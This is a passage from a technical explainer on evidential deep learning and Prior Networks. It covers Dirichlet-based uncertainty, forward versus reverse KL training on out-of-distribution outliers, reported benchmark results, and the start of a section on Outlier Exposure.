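# Training uncertainty-aware neural networks on out-of-distribution data: how it limits evidence, and how it fails

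## What is evidence in a neural network, and why train on out-of-distribution data?

Evidential deep learning (EDL) is a family of methods for building neural networks that output both a prediction and an amount of evidence for it. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier trained on handwritten digits divides 100% of its probability among the ten digits, even when the picture shows a cat. An evidential classifier can also output almost no evidence for any digit, and its operator can then send the picture to a person instead of acting on a guess.

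Getting a network to do this reliably is hardest on inputs unlike its training data. One common method is to train the network on such inputs too, and penalise any evidence it produces for them.

Inputs from the distribution that a network learned to classify are in-distribution (ID) for that network, and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, a handwritten letter is OOD for a digit classifier but ID for a letter classifier. These terms also apply beyond images. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) examines language models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, where the answer options serve as the classes.

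### Two ways of being unsure

Aleatoric uncertainty, also called data uncertainty, comes from noise or from overlap between the classes. For example, a hurried pen stroke may be a 1 or a 7, and more labelled digits won't settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. A digit classifier has high epistemic uncertainty when given a Greek letter.

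The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the available information. More examples of the same kind don't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but *JUCAL* (2026) points out that an extra measurement can. For example, recording the motion of the pen as well as the ink may make it possible to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss. Most people treat the toss as pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and would see everyone else's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge.

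Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, separate out a further category, distributional uncertainty, which arises when a test input doesn't match the training data. They make this distinction to help a network's owner decide whether to collect and label more data like that input. Doing so is worthwhile if the network is uncertain because the input is unfamiliar, but wastes money if it is uncertain because two classes overlap.

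Not everyone accepts these categories as they stand. *Position* (2025) describes a learner with only two hypotheses left, which completely contradict each other. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many are left. There is a separate dispute over whether the scores below should be called "epistemic".

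### What a softmax output leaves out

A standard classifier with $K$ classes computes one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network outputs a single list of probabilities, which can be ambiguous. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), illustrates this with two classes that form overlapping clusters. If the network gives each class 50%, the input may lie in the overlap, where the training data support 50–50 as the correct answer, or far from both clusters, where no training data support it. Because the output is the same in both cases, processing it afterwards cannot recover the difference.

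Softmax often favors one class even when the input is unfamiliar. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) gradually rotated an image of a 1 and fed it to a small digit classifier. The network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, giving the wrong digits quite high probability. The usual cross-entropy loss helps explain this. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. As Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) explain in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, its gradient at each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is zero for every logit only when the correct class has probability one. Where the training classes separate cleanly, training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart, and nothing in the loss limits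 how far that confidence extends beyond the training data.

### The Dirichlet distribution

The evidential remedy is to output a distribution over lists of probabilities. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive concentration parameter $\alpha_k$ per class:

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{p}\mid\boldsymbol\alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)}\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k-1}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k$$

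Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The mean of the distribution gives the ordinary class probabilities, $\hat p_k = \alpha_k/S$. The sum $S$ is the precision. With the mean fixed, a higher $S$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean.

In Bayesian statistics, a flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to one, treats every list of probabilities as equally plausible. Each observed example of class $k$ then adds one to $\alpha_k$. Sensoy and colleagues apply the same counting to the network's output. They define evidence $e_k \ge 0$ by $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, and they measure the absence of evidence by the ratio $u = K/S$, now called vacuity. Vacuity equals one when there is no evidence and falls towards zero as evidence accumulates. However, an evidential network computes $e_k$ from its weights, through a function that can't go negative, rather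 than by looking up how many similar examples it has seen. The result can be read as a count only if training has made it behave like one.

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and three outputs it might give.

- Dir(101, 1, 1) has 100 units of evidence for "cat" and none for anything else. This is a confident prediction.
- Dir(34, 34, 34) has 33 units for each class. It corresponds to knowing this sort of picture well, and knowing that the classes overlap there.
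- Dir(1, 1, 1) has no evidence and represents ignorance.

| | Dir(101, 1, 1) | Dir(34, 34, 34) | Dir(1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probabilities | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Precision | 103 | 102 | 3 |
| Vacuity | 0.029 | 0.029 | 1 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.1092 | 1.0986 | 1.0986 |
| Expected data entropy (nats) | 0.1010 | 1.0889 | 0.8333 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0082 | 0.0097 | 0.2653 |
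| Differential entropy (nats) | −7.27 | −3.45 | −0.69 |

Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over the classes, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The total entropy depends only on the mean probabilities, so, like a softmax output, it is the same for Dir(34, 34, 34) and Dir(1, 1, 1).

Mutual information removes it. Draw many lists of probabilities from the Dirichlet, compute the entropy of each, and average. The average is the expected data entropy, the part of the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew the right list. Subtract it from the total:

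$$I = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{S}\left[\ln\frac{\alpha_k}{S} - \psi(\alpha_k+1) + \psi(S+1)\right]$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. For Dir(1, 1, 1) the sum reduces to $\ln 3 - (\tfrac12 + \tfrac13)$, or about 0.265 nats. The confident output scores about 0.008 and the overlap output about 0.010, so both sit near zero while ignorance stands well clear of them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces this way of splitting entropy to work on Bayesian experimental design in the 1950s, and argues that the two-way view behind it contains contradictions.

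Malinin and Gales also use differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet itself is:

$$h = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_k) - \ln\Gamma(S) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k-1)\left[\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi(S)\right]$$

Negative values are normal for continuous distributions. With three classes, the flat Dirichlet has the highest value, −0.69. This score ranks ignorance as the most uncertain output, but it also scores the overlap case (−3.45) well above the confident one (−7.27), although their precision is nearly equal. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that differential entropy reflects some data uncertainty. Vacuity reflects none here, since it depends only on $K$ and $S$.

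Researchers mostly compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more uncertain than a random ID input, with ties counting half. A perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. Suppose half of the ID photographs receive Dir(101, 1, 1), the other half Dir(34, 34, 34), and every OOD photograph Dir(1, 1, 1). Mutual information then has an AUROC of 100%. Total entropy has only 75%, because it is the same for the overlap cases, Dir(34, 34, 34), as for the OOD photographs.

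AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so a high value doesn't show that the amounts of evidence are sensible. The scores must also be comparable between ID and OOD inputs. Vacuity has the number of classes in its numerator, so McNamara requires ID and OOD inputs to have the same number of classes when vacuity is the score.

### Cross-entropy does not fix the precision

It would be convenient if ordinary training produced these shapes by itself. It can't, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the mean. Written for a Dirichlet output with correct class $y$, the loss is

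$$-\ln\hat p_y = -\ln\frac{\alpha_y}{S}$$

Multiplying every concentration parameter by a constant $c$ leaves the loss unchanged, because $c$ cancels. For example, multiplying the parameters of Dir(1, 1, 1) by 34 gives Dir(34, 34, 34), and both have a loss of $\ln 3$ whether the photograph shows a cat, a dog or a fox. The loss therefore doesn't measure total concentration, the one difference that matters here.

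Malinin and Gales note that when a network sets $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output, so any standard classifier already outputs a Dirichlet of a sort. Adding about 3.53 to all the logits multiplies each concentration by 34 but doesn't change the predicted probabilities. If training doesn't constrain the precision, which is the sum of the concentrations, its value depends on the starting weights and the course of training.

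### The original evidential loss

Sensoy and colleagues proposed a loss that does depend on the precision. They considered three candidates, one of which is the cross-entropy of the mean given above, and chose a squared-error version because the others produced excessive evidence and less stable results. With $y_k$ equal to one for the correct class and zero otherwise, the loss for one example is

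$$\sum_{k}\left(\hat p_k-y_k\right)^2 \;+\; \frac{1-\sum_{k}\hat p_k^{\,2}}{S+1}$$

The sum on the left is the prediction error, and the fraction on the right is the variance of the Dirichlet, added up over the classes. For a photograph of a cat, Dir(101, 1, 1) has a loss of about 0.001, Dir(34, 34, 34) about 0.67 and Dir(1, 1, 1) about 0.83. The last two no longer tie, but the network can now reduce its loss just by increasing the evidence, because at a fixed mean, more evidence always lowers the variance.

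A penalty counteracts this for the wrong classes. It resets the correct class's parameter in the predicted Dirichlet to one, then measures the KL divergence (how far one distribution is from another) between the result and the flat Dirichlet. On a photograph of a cat, evidence for "dog" therefore raises the penalty considerably, but evidence for "cat" doesn't affect it. The penalty's weight rises from zero to one over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network can learn something before the penalty takes full effect.

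The penalty works as intended on clean examples, but where classes overlap it also removes evidence the network should keep. If pictures of a certain kind are cats, dogs and foxes equally often, the right output is something like Dir(34, 34, 34). Whichever label a given picture carries, that output puts 66 units of evidence on wrong classes. This adds a penalty of about 3.9 nats, while the lower variance reduces the loss by only 0.16. Among outputs of the form Dir($c$, $c$, $c$), the full loss is lowest at a $c$ of about 1.08, which is almost no evidence. The loss therefore drives the network towards the output that represents ignorance, even though it has ample data on such pictures.

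Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, found signs of this in practice. They trained 90 digit classifiers with the evidential loss. For each digit, they compared the networks' uncertainty with the share of images classified correctly, and found a correlation of −0.998. The uncertainty, which is meant to measure ignorance, closely tracked how often the networks misclassified each digit.

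Networks that output evidence can also be hard to train. Pandey and colleagues prove that when a network gives a training example zero evidence for every class, the output reserved for unfamiliar inputs, the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from that example. One version of the original method reached about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, nearly 40 points below a standard softmax network.

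### Evidence away from the training data

The original loss is a sum over labelled ID examples, so it doesn't measure the network's output on other inputs. If two networks agree on every ID example, their losses are equal even if one outputs Dir(1, 1, 1) on X-rays and the other outputs Dir(101, 1, 1). Training on ID data alone therefore doesn't distinguish the cautious network from the confident one. The output on an X-ray depends on the architecture, the optimiser and how the learned features respond to images unlike those in the training set.

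Networks sometimes do give high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Sensoy and colleagues trained a network on digits and tested it on letters, and its predictions were much closer to maximum entropy than those of the Bayesian and ensemble methods they compared it with. On the rotated 1, uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. However, Ulmer and colleagues warn that the Dirichlet shapes shown in this literature are idealized, and that ordinary training does not push a network to produce them.

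Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, trained networks with the original evidential loss on two datasets and used vacuity to detect inputs from other datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC was between 80% and 83%. For networks trained on microscope images of blood cells, it was 31% against images of colorectal tissue, 43% against kidney cells and 15% against abdominal CT scans, all worse than the 50% expected from guessing. An AUROC of 15% means that in roughly 85 of 100 random pairs of a CT scan and a blood cell image, the network had more evidence for its label on the CT scan.

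Their explanation is that the loss doesn't penalise evidence for the correct class, so training can lower the loss by inflating the network's internal features and weights. An unfamiliar image that happens to activate those features strongly then receives a large amount of evidence, whatever it depicts. They checked this for the medical images on a few sample pictures, so the support is suggestive at best. Their own loss, which penalises evidence for all classes and is used with a final layer that caps evidence, raised the average AUROC on the blood-cell task from 30% to 75% without any OOD data. So the failure isn't inevitable, but the improvement comes from added constraints on the network, since the ID data contain no information about CT scans.

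The direct way to supply that information is to add a batch of OOD examples, or training outliers, to the labelled photographs in the training set, and to add a term to the loss that penalises any output other than a flat Dirichlet on these outliers. Malinin and Gales call a network trained this way a Prior Network. The two imaginary networks no longer tie, provided that X-rays, or something sufficiently like them, are among the outliers. The experiment by Davies and colleagues found a side benefit for Prior Networks, in that the correlation between accuracy and uncertainty weakened from −0.998 to −0.40.

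ID data come from a definite source, so one can always draw more. OOD data are everything else, and they have no distribution of their own to sample from. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about $10^{1888}$ forms. Almost every image drawn uniformly from these would be static, and training on them would teach a network to recognise static but probably little about letters or X-rays. Somebody therefore has to choose the outliers by guessing what inputs the network will receive in use. Pandey and colleagues train without OOD data because, they argue, such data may not be available in real settings. Malinin and Gales, who concede that the true OOD distribution is unknown, suggest either generating artificial points at the edge of the training data or using another dataset. For their CIFAR-10 classifier they used CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of other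 objects had to represent everything else a camera could record.

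## How do Prior Networks penalise evidence on out-of-distribution inputs?

Malinin and Gales train a Prior Network by giving every training example a target Dirichlet distribution. A labelled in-distribution photograph gets a sharp target centred on its class, and a training outlier gets a flat one. The loss is the KL divergence between the target and the network's output, so it rises when the network produces evidence on an outlier or too little evidence on an in-distribution photograph. The original 2018 loss also lowered the evidence wherever classes overlap, which they fixed in 2019 by swapping the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence.

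### The two targets

The KL divergence is an average log ratio, taken over points drawn from whichever distribution comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,Q] = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ln P - \ln Q\right]$$

Write $\boldsymbol\alpha(x)$ for the concentrations that the network outputs for input $x$, and $\boldsymbol\beta^{(y)}$ for the target concentrations when the label is $y$. The loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\beta^{(y)})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha(x))\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf 1)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha(x))\right]$$

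With the target first, this is the forward KL loss.

Malinin and Gales justify the flat target, $\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf 1)$, by the principle of insufficient reason, because the network has no grounds for preferring one list of class probabilities to another on an outlier. Their follow-up on deliberately manipulated images, *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018), adds that the flat target has the highest entropy of any Dirichlet.

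If the sharp target put all of its probability on "certainly a cat", it would be an infinitely tall spike, and the loss would be very hard to minimise. The original paper therefore fixed the target precision by hand and moved a small share of the target mean to each wrong class. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) uses a simpler target, which gives the correct class a concentration of $\beta+1$ and every other class a concentration of 1. With $\beta = 100$, the target for a cat is Dir(101, 1, 1), the confident output from the three-class example. So $\beta$ is the amount of evidence that the network should output for an ID photograph, and the target precision is $\beta + K$.

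The data don't determine $\beta$. In 2018 Malinin and Gales set the target precision to 1,000 for handwritten digits and to 100 for CIFAR-10. A class with fifty training photographs would get the same target as a class with fifty thousand, so a Prior Network's evidence isn't a count of examples, even though the Bayesian reading of the Dirichlet suggests it is. It behaves more like a tunable setting. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, varied an equivalent setting from 10 to 10,000 in evidential networks trained on CIFAR-10, and OOD detection always improved as the target evidence rose.

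The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the outliers count relative to the ID data. The 2018 loss had no such weight, which amounts to $\gamma = 1$. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), one reviewer asked how sensitive the results were to $\beta$ and how $\gamma$ was chosen. Both questions are fair, because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ largely determine how much evidence the network should output and where.

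### Forward KL fails where classes overlap

The flaw is in the ID half of the loss. Suppose a set of photographs is too blurred to identify, and a third show cats, a third dogs and a third foxes. Each photograph has a single label, so the target is Dir(101, 1, 1) for the cats, Dir(1, 101, 1) for the dogs and Dir(1, 1, 101) for the foxes. The network can't tell these photographs apart, so it has to give them all the same output, and the best output is the one with the lowest average loss across the three targets.

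Let $r_c$ be the share of these photographs with label $c$. Only the $-\ln Q$ part of the divergence depends on the network, and averaging an expectation over several distributions is the same as taking it once over their mixture. Therefore

$$\sum_c r_c\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\beta^{(c)})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\!\left[\sum_c r_c\,\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\beta^{(c)})\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)\right] + \text{constant}$$

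The effective target is a mixture with one peak at "certainly a cat", one at "certainly a dog" and one at "certainly a fox". It has almost no probability near the right answer, "a third each". Forward KL is very large if the output has almost no probability where the target has some, so the output has to spread over all three peaks, which it can only do with a low precision.

One can work out how low. At the minimum, the average of each $\ln p_k$ under the output equals its average under the mixture:

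$$\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(S) = \sum_c r_c\left[\psi\big(\beta^{(c)}_k\big) - \psi(\beta+K)\right]$$

With equal shares and $\beta = 100$, the right-hand side is about −3.48, and the solution is roughly Dir(0.22, 0.22, 0.22). Its precision is about 0.66, compared with 3 for the flat Dirichlet, and its mutual information is about 0.66 nats, compared with 0.27. By both measures, the best possible network would show more epistemic uncertainty about a kind of photograph that appears thousands of times in the training data than about an outlier.

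Even partial overlap lowers the precision. If 98% of the photographs are labelled "cat" and 1% each are labelled "dog" and "fox", the same equation gives about Dir(5.0, 0.3, 0.3). A 2% rate of stray labels therefore cuts the precision from 103 to under 6.

Differential entropy partly hides the problem. When all the concentrations are below one, the density piles up in the corners, which lowers differential entropy. Dir(0.22, 0.22, 0.22) scores about −4.2, well below the flat Dirichlet's −0.69. This distribution therefore looks in-distribution by differential entropy but OOD by mutual information. This may be why differential entropy was the better score in 2018, most clearly in a test with noisy digits.

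### Reverse KL averages the concentrations

The 2019 loss puts the network's output first, as $\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\beta^{(y)})]$, and does the same for the outliers. Averaging over the labels now means averaging the logarithms of the targets. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its concentrations, apart from a term that doesn't depend on $\mathbf p$:

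$$\sum_c r_c \ln \mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf p\mid\boldsymbol\beta^{(c)}) = \sum_k(\bar\beta_k - 1)\ln p_k + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar{\boldsymbol\beta} = \sum_c r_c\,\boldsymbol\beta^{(c)}$$

The right-hand side is the log density of a single Dirichlet whose concentrations are the averages of the targets'. So the average loss is $\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\bar{\boldsymbol\beta})]$ plus a constant, and its minimum is at $\boldsymbol\alpha = \bar{\boldsymbol\beta}$.

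For the blurred photographs this gives Dir(34.3, 34.3, 34.3), almost exactly the overlap output from the three-class example. For the 98% cats it gives Dir(99, 2, 2). The precision is 103 in both cases because disagreement among the labels moves evidence between classes without removing any. The original evidential loss of Sensoy and colleagues fails here because it drives the evidence for the blurred photographs almost to zero.

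Malinin and Gales tested the argument on artificial data with three heavily overlapping clusters, one per class, surrounded by a thin shell of outliers. They used $\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$ for both losses. After forward KL training, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data, which matches the calculation above. After reverse KL training, mutual information was low inside the data and high outside it, and the expected data entropy peaked where the clusters overlapped.

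Reverse KL has a practical advantage too. For a labelled example, the loss works out as

$$\beta\left[\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)\right] - h(\boldsymbol\alpha) + \text{constant}$$

where $h$ is the differential entropy. For large concentrations $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm, so the bracket is close to $-\ln(\alpha_y/S)$, the ordinary cross-entropy. The reverse loss therefore contains roughly $\beta$ times the usual classification loss, plus terms that hold the precision near $\beta + K$. Shen and colleagues note that forward KL needs a separate cross-entropy term to reach high accuracy and that reverse KL doesn't.

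In an ideal network, the loss would produce equal precision for all ID inputs, but real networks fall short of this. In *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) trained reverse KL networks and used the precision alone to detect misclassified ID images. If every ID image had the same precision, the AUROC would be 50%. It was 88.7% on CIFAR-10 and 73.1% on CIFAR-100, so the networks tended to give less evidence to the images they got wrong. Nandy and colleagues attribute this to the loss, because even at equal precision, Dir(34, 34, 34) is flatter than a Dirichlet concentrated in one corner, which brings ambiguous photographs closer to the flat target for outliers. Another possible reason is that hard photographs look more like the outliers. Nandy and colleagues propose pushing outliers to concentrations well below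 one, such as Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which has a mutual information of 0.84 nats. Forward KL unintentionally produced the same kind of output for overlapping classes.

The reverse KL loss separates aleatoric from distributional uncertainty at its minimum, but the precision results suggest that trained networks achieve this separation only in part. Descriptions of the method tend to leave out this limitation. For example, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a review from July 2026, credits Prior Networks with a clean separation of the two.

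### What evidence costs on an outlier

On an outlier the order of the two distributions matters less, since every outlier has the same target and there is nothing to average. Both orders give a minimum of zero at the flat Dirichlet. They differ in how steeply the penalty rises away from it. In the reverse order the penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf 1)\right] = -\ln\Gamma(K) - h(\boldsymbol\alpha)$$

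The first term, $-\ln\Gamma(K)$, is the differential entropy of the flat Dirichlet, the highest possible. The penalty is therefore the gap between the output's differential entropy and that maximum. For the three outputs in the running example, suppose the photograph is now an outlier, say a picture of a lorry:

| Output for the lorry | Reverse KL penalty (nats) | Forward KL penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
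| Dir(101, 1, 1) | 6.58 | 141 |
| Dir(34, 34, 34) | 2.76 | 36 |
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows how a Prior Network differs from a softmax classifier. Dir(34, 34, 34) gives each class a probability of one third, so a penalty on the class probabilities alone would be zero. The Dirichlet penalty is positive because the network outputs 99 units of evidence for this even split when it should output none.

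The reverse penalty on outliers is small compared with the losses on ID photographs. For a cat, the reverse loss is about 141 nats if the network outputs Dir(1, 1, 1) and about 519 if it outputs Dir(1, 101, 1), a confident "dog". At $\gamma = 1$, a flat output for one cat therefore adds as much to the total loss as confident, wrong outputs for 21 lorries. This imbalance is a plausible reason to use a larger $\gamma$. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Malinin and Gales used $\gamma = 1$ for forward KL and $\gamma = 10$ for reverse KL.

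The weight also settles what happens where ID photographs and outliers look alike. The same averaging applies across the two halves of the reverse loss, with the flat target as one more item in the average. Let $f_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of ID data and outliers at $x$. The evidence for class $k$ that minimises the loss is then

$$e_k(x) = \beta\, r_k(x)\,\frac{f_{\text{in}}(x)}{f_{\text{in}}(x) + \gamma f_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

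Suppose a certain kind of picture is equally common among the labelled cats and the outliers. With $\gamma = 1$ the network should output Dir(51, 1, 1) for such a picture, and with $\gamma = 10$ about Dir(10, 1, 1). A high $\gamma$ therefore makes the network more cautious on outliers but also reduces its evidence on ID photographs that resemble them.

The fraction in the formula is undefined where both densities are zero. The loss doesn't constrain the evidence there, so a network trained only on pets and lorries may still be confident about an X-ray.

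### The 2018 experiments

Malinin and Gales first tested the forward KL loss on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They generated outliers for training with factor analysis, a statistical model that here built each image from 50 random factors. They raised the variance of those factors, which pushed the generated images towards the edge of the digit data.

The test outliers were characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. A plain network scored by entropy already reached an AUROC of 98.8% on them, and the Prior Network reached 100.0%. A harder test used Semeion, a small set of handwritten digits from another source, on which the AUROC rose from 92.9% to 99.7%. The paper counts this as a success, which is odd because Semeion has the same ten classes as MNIST. The difference is a covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the right answers stay the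 same. Someone who wants to read digits might prefer a network that reads Semeion's digits as well.

For photographs they trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, and added the cross-entropy term to the loss. They compared the Prior Network with a plain network and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off and averages the results. Besides SVHN, the test sets included LSUN, which consists of photographs of scenes, and TinyImageNet, which consists of small photographs of objects. The AUROC figures, in per cent, were:

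| Test images | Plain network, entropy | Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | Prior Network, entropy | Prior Network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| LSUN | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100, held-out images | 87.2 | 87.5 | 95.7 | 95.8 |

The held-out CIFAR-100 images come from the same dataset as the training outliers, so a high figure there is expected. The other test sets are more informative because the network was not trained on any of their images. TinyImageNet is the hardest of these because its photographs look most like CIFAR-10's.

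Almost all of the improvement appears even with ordinary entropy as the score. On SVHN, training on outliers raised the AUROC by 7.4 points, and switching to differential entropy added 0.3. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the datasets, whose classes are distinct enough that there is little data uncertainty to confuse with uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs. Even so, these figures support training on outliers much more than they support using a Dirichlet.

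A later comparison by Nandy and colleagues gave a similar result. They trained a reverse KL Prior Network and an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 as outliers for both. They trained the classifier with Outlier Exposure, a method that trains it to give equal class probabilities on outliers. With TinyImageNet as the out-of-distribution test set, the Prior Network had an AUROC of 97.8% and the classifier 98.2%. With LSUN, the figures were 98.7% and 98.4%.

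The Prior Network was slightly less accurate than the plain network, with error rates of 8.5% versus 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% versus 0.4% on MNIST.

### The 2019 experiments

The 2019 paper dropped the cross-entropy term and compared the two orders of KL directly, with five training runs for each kind of network. It also included an ensemble, which averages the predictions of five plain networks. The error rates, in per cent, were:

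| Dataset | Plain network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | not reported | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.7 | not reported | 40.3 | 36.9 |

Compared with the plain network, forward KL nearly doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10, while reverse KL lowered it slightly. The MNIST and TinyImageNet networks were trained without outliers, so those rows test only the in-distribution half of the loss.

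The mixture argument doesn't fully explain the 14.7%. In the equation for the forward KL minimum, a class with a larger share of the labels always gets a larger concentration. An ideal network would therefore rank the classes correctly under either loss and get only the precision wrong. The extra errors must come from how real networks train. Malinin and Gales warned in 2018 that very sharp targets make the forward loss hard to optimise, and the cross-entropy term they used then probably hid much of the problem.

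For OOD detection, the CIFAR-10 networks again used CIFAR-100 as outliers, and the CIFAR-100 networks used TinyImageNet. With mutual information as the score, the AUROC figures, in per cent, were:

| Trained on | Test images | Ensemble | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
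| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.9 | not reported | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.6 | not reported | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | not reported | 57.8 |

For the CIFAR-10 networks, reverse KL's advantage over forward KL on SVHN is smaller than the variation between training runs, but on LSUN and TinyImageNet it is three to four points and looks real. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still presents reverse KL as the improved form of the method, and these results support that. However, Shen and colleagues later found no clear advantage from training on outliers at all.

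The NeurIPS reviewers found the theory more convincing than the experiments. One noted that a standard wide residual network had an error rate of about 4% on CIFAR-10, half that of the paper's baseline. The same reviewer noted that the paper compared its method only with its own reimplementations of rival methods. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, accepted the paper mainly for its argument that reverse KL is conceptually right and forward KL wrong, and agreed that the evaluation needed work.

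The worst result, in the last row of the table, came from the network trained on CIFAR-100. It barely distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 ones, with an AUROC of 57.8%, although it had also trained on 100,000 outlier photographs from TinyImageNet. The ensemble, trained without outliers, reached 76.5%. Malinin and Gales attribute the failure to the classifier and the choice of outliers, and expect outliers that contrast better with the in-distribution data to help.

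## What other penalties are used, and where does the out-of-distribution data come from?

Besides the Prior Network loss, three penalties for confidence on training outliers are common. On outliers, Outlier Exposure pushes an ordinary classifier towards equal class probabilities, an energy loss limits the sum of the exponentiated logits, and a third method trains the classifier to put them in a separate class. With the same outliers and similar training, the three methods detect unfamiliar inputs about equally well on average. The source of the outliers matters more, and varied collections of real images or text have done better than noise or generated images in direct comparisons. However, outliers that help a model detect inputs far from the training classes often don't help it detect close ones.

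### Equal class probabilities

Outlier Exposure adds one term to a classifier's usual loss. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\ln \hat p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln \hat p_k(x)\right]$$

The added term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes and the network's class probabilities. On an outlier, its gradient with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $\lambda(\hat p_k - 1/K)$, so training lowers the logits of classes with probability above $1/K$ and raises those of classes below it. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so the penalty narrows the gaps between logits without pushing their average up or down.

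Outlier Exposure constrains only the class probabilities, so for a picture of a lorry it gives Dir(34, 34, 34) and Dir(1, 1, 1) the same penalty.

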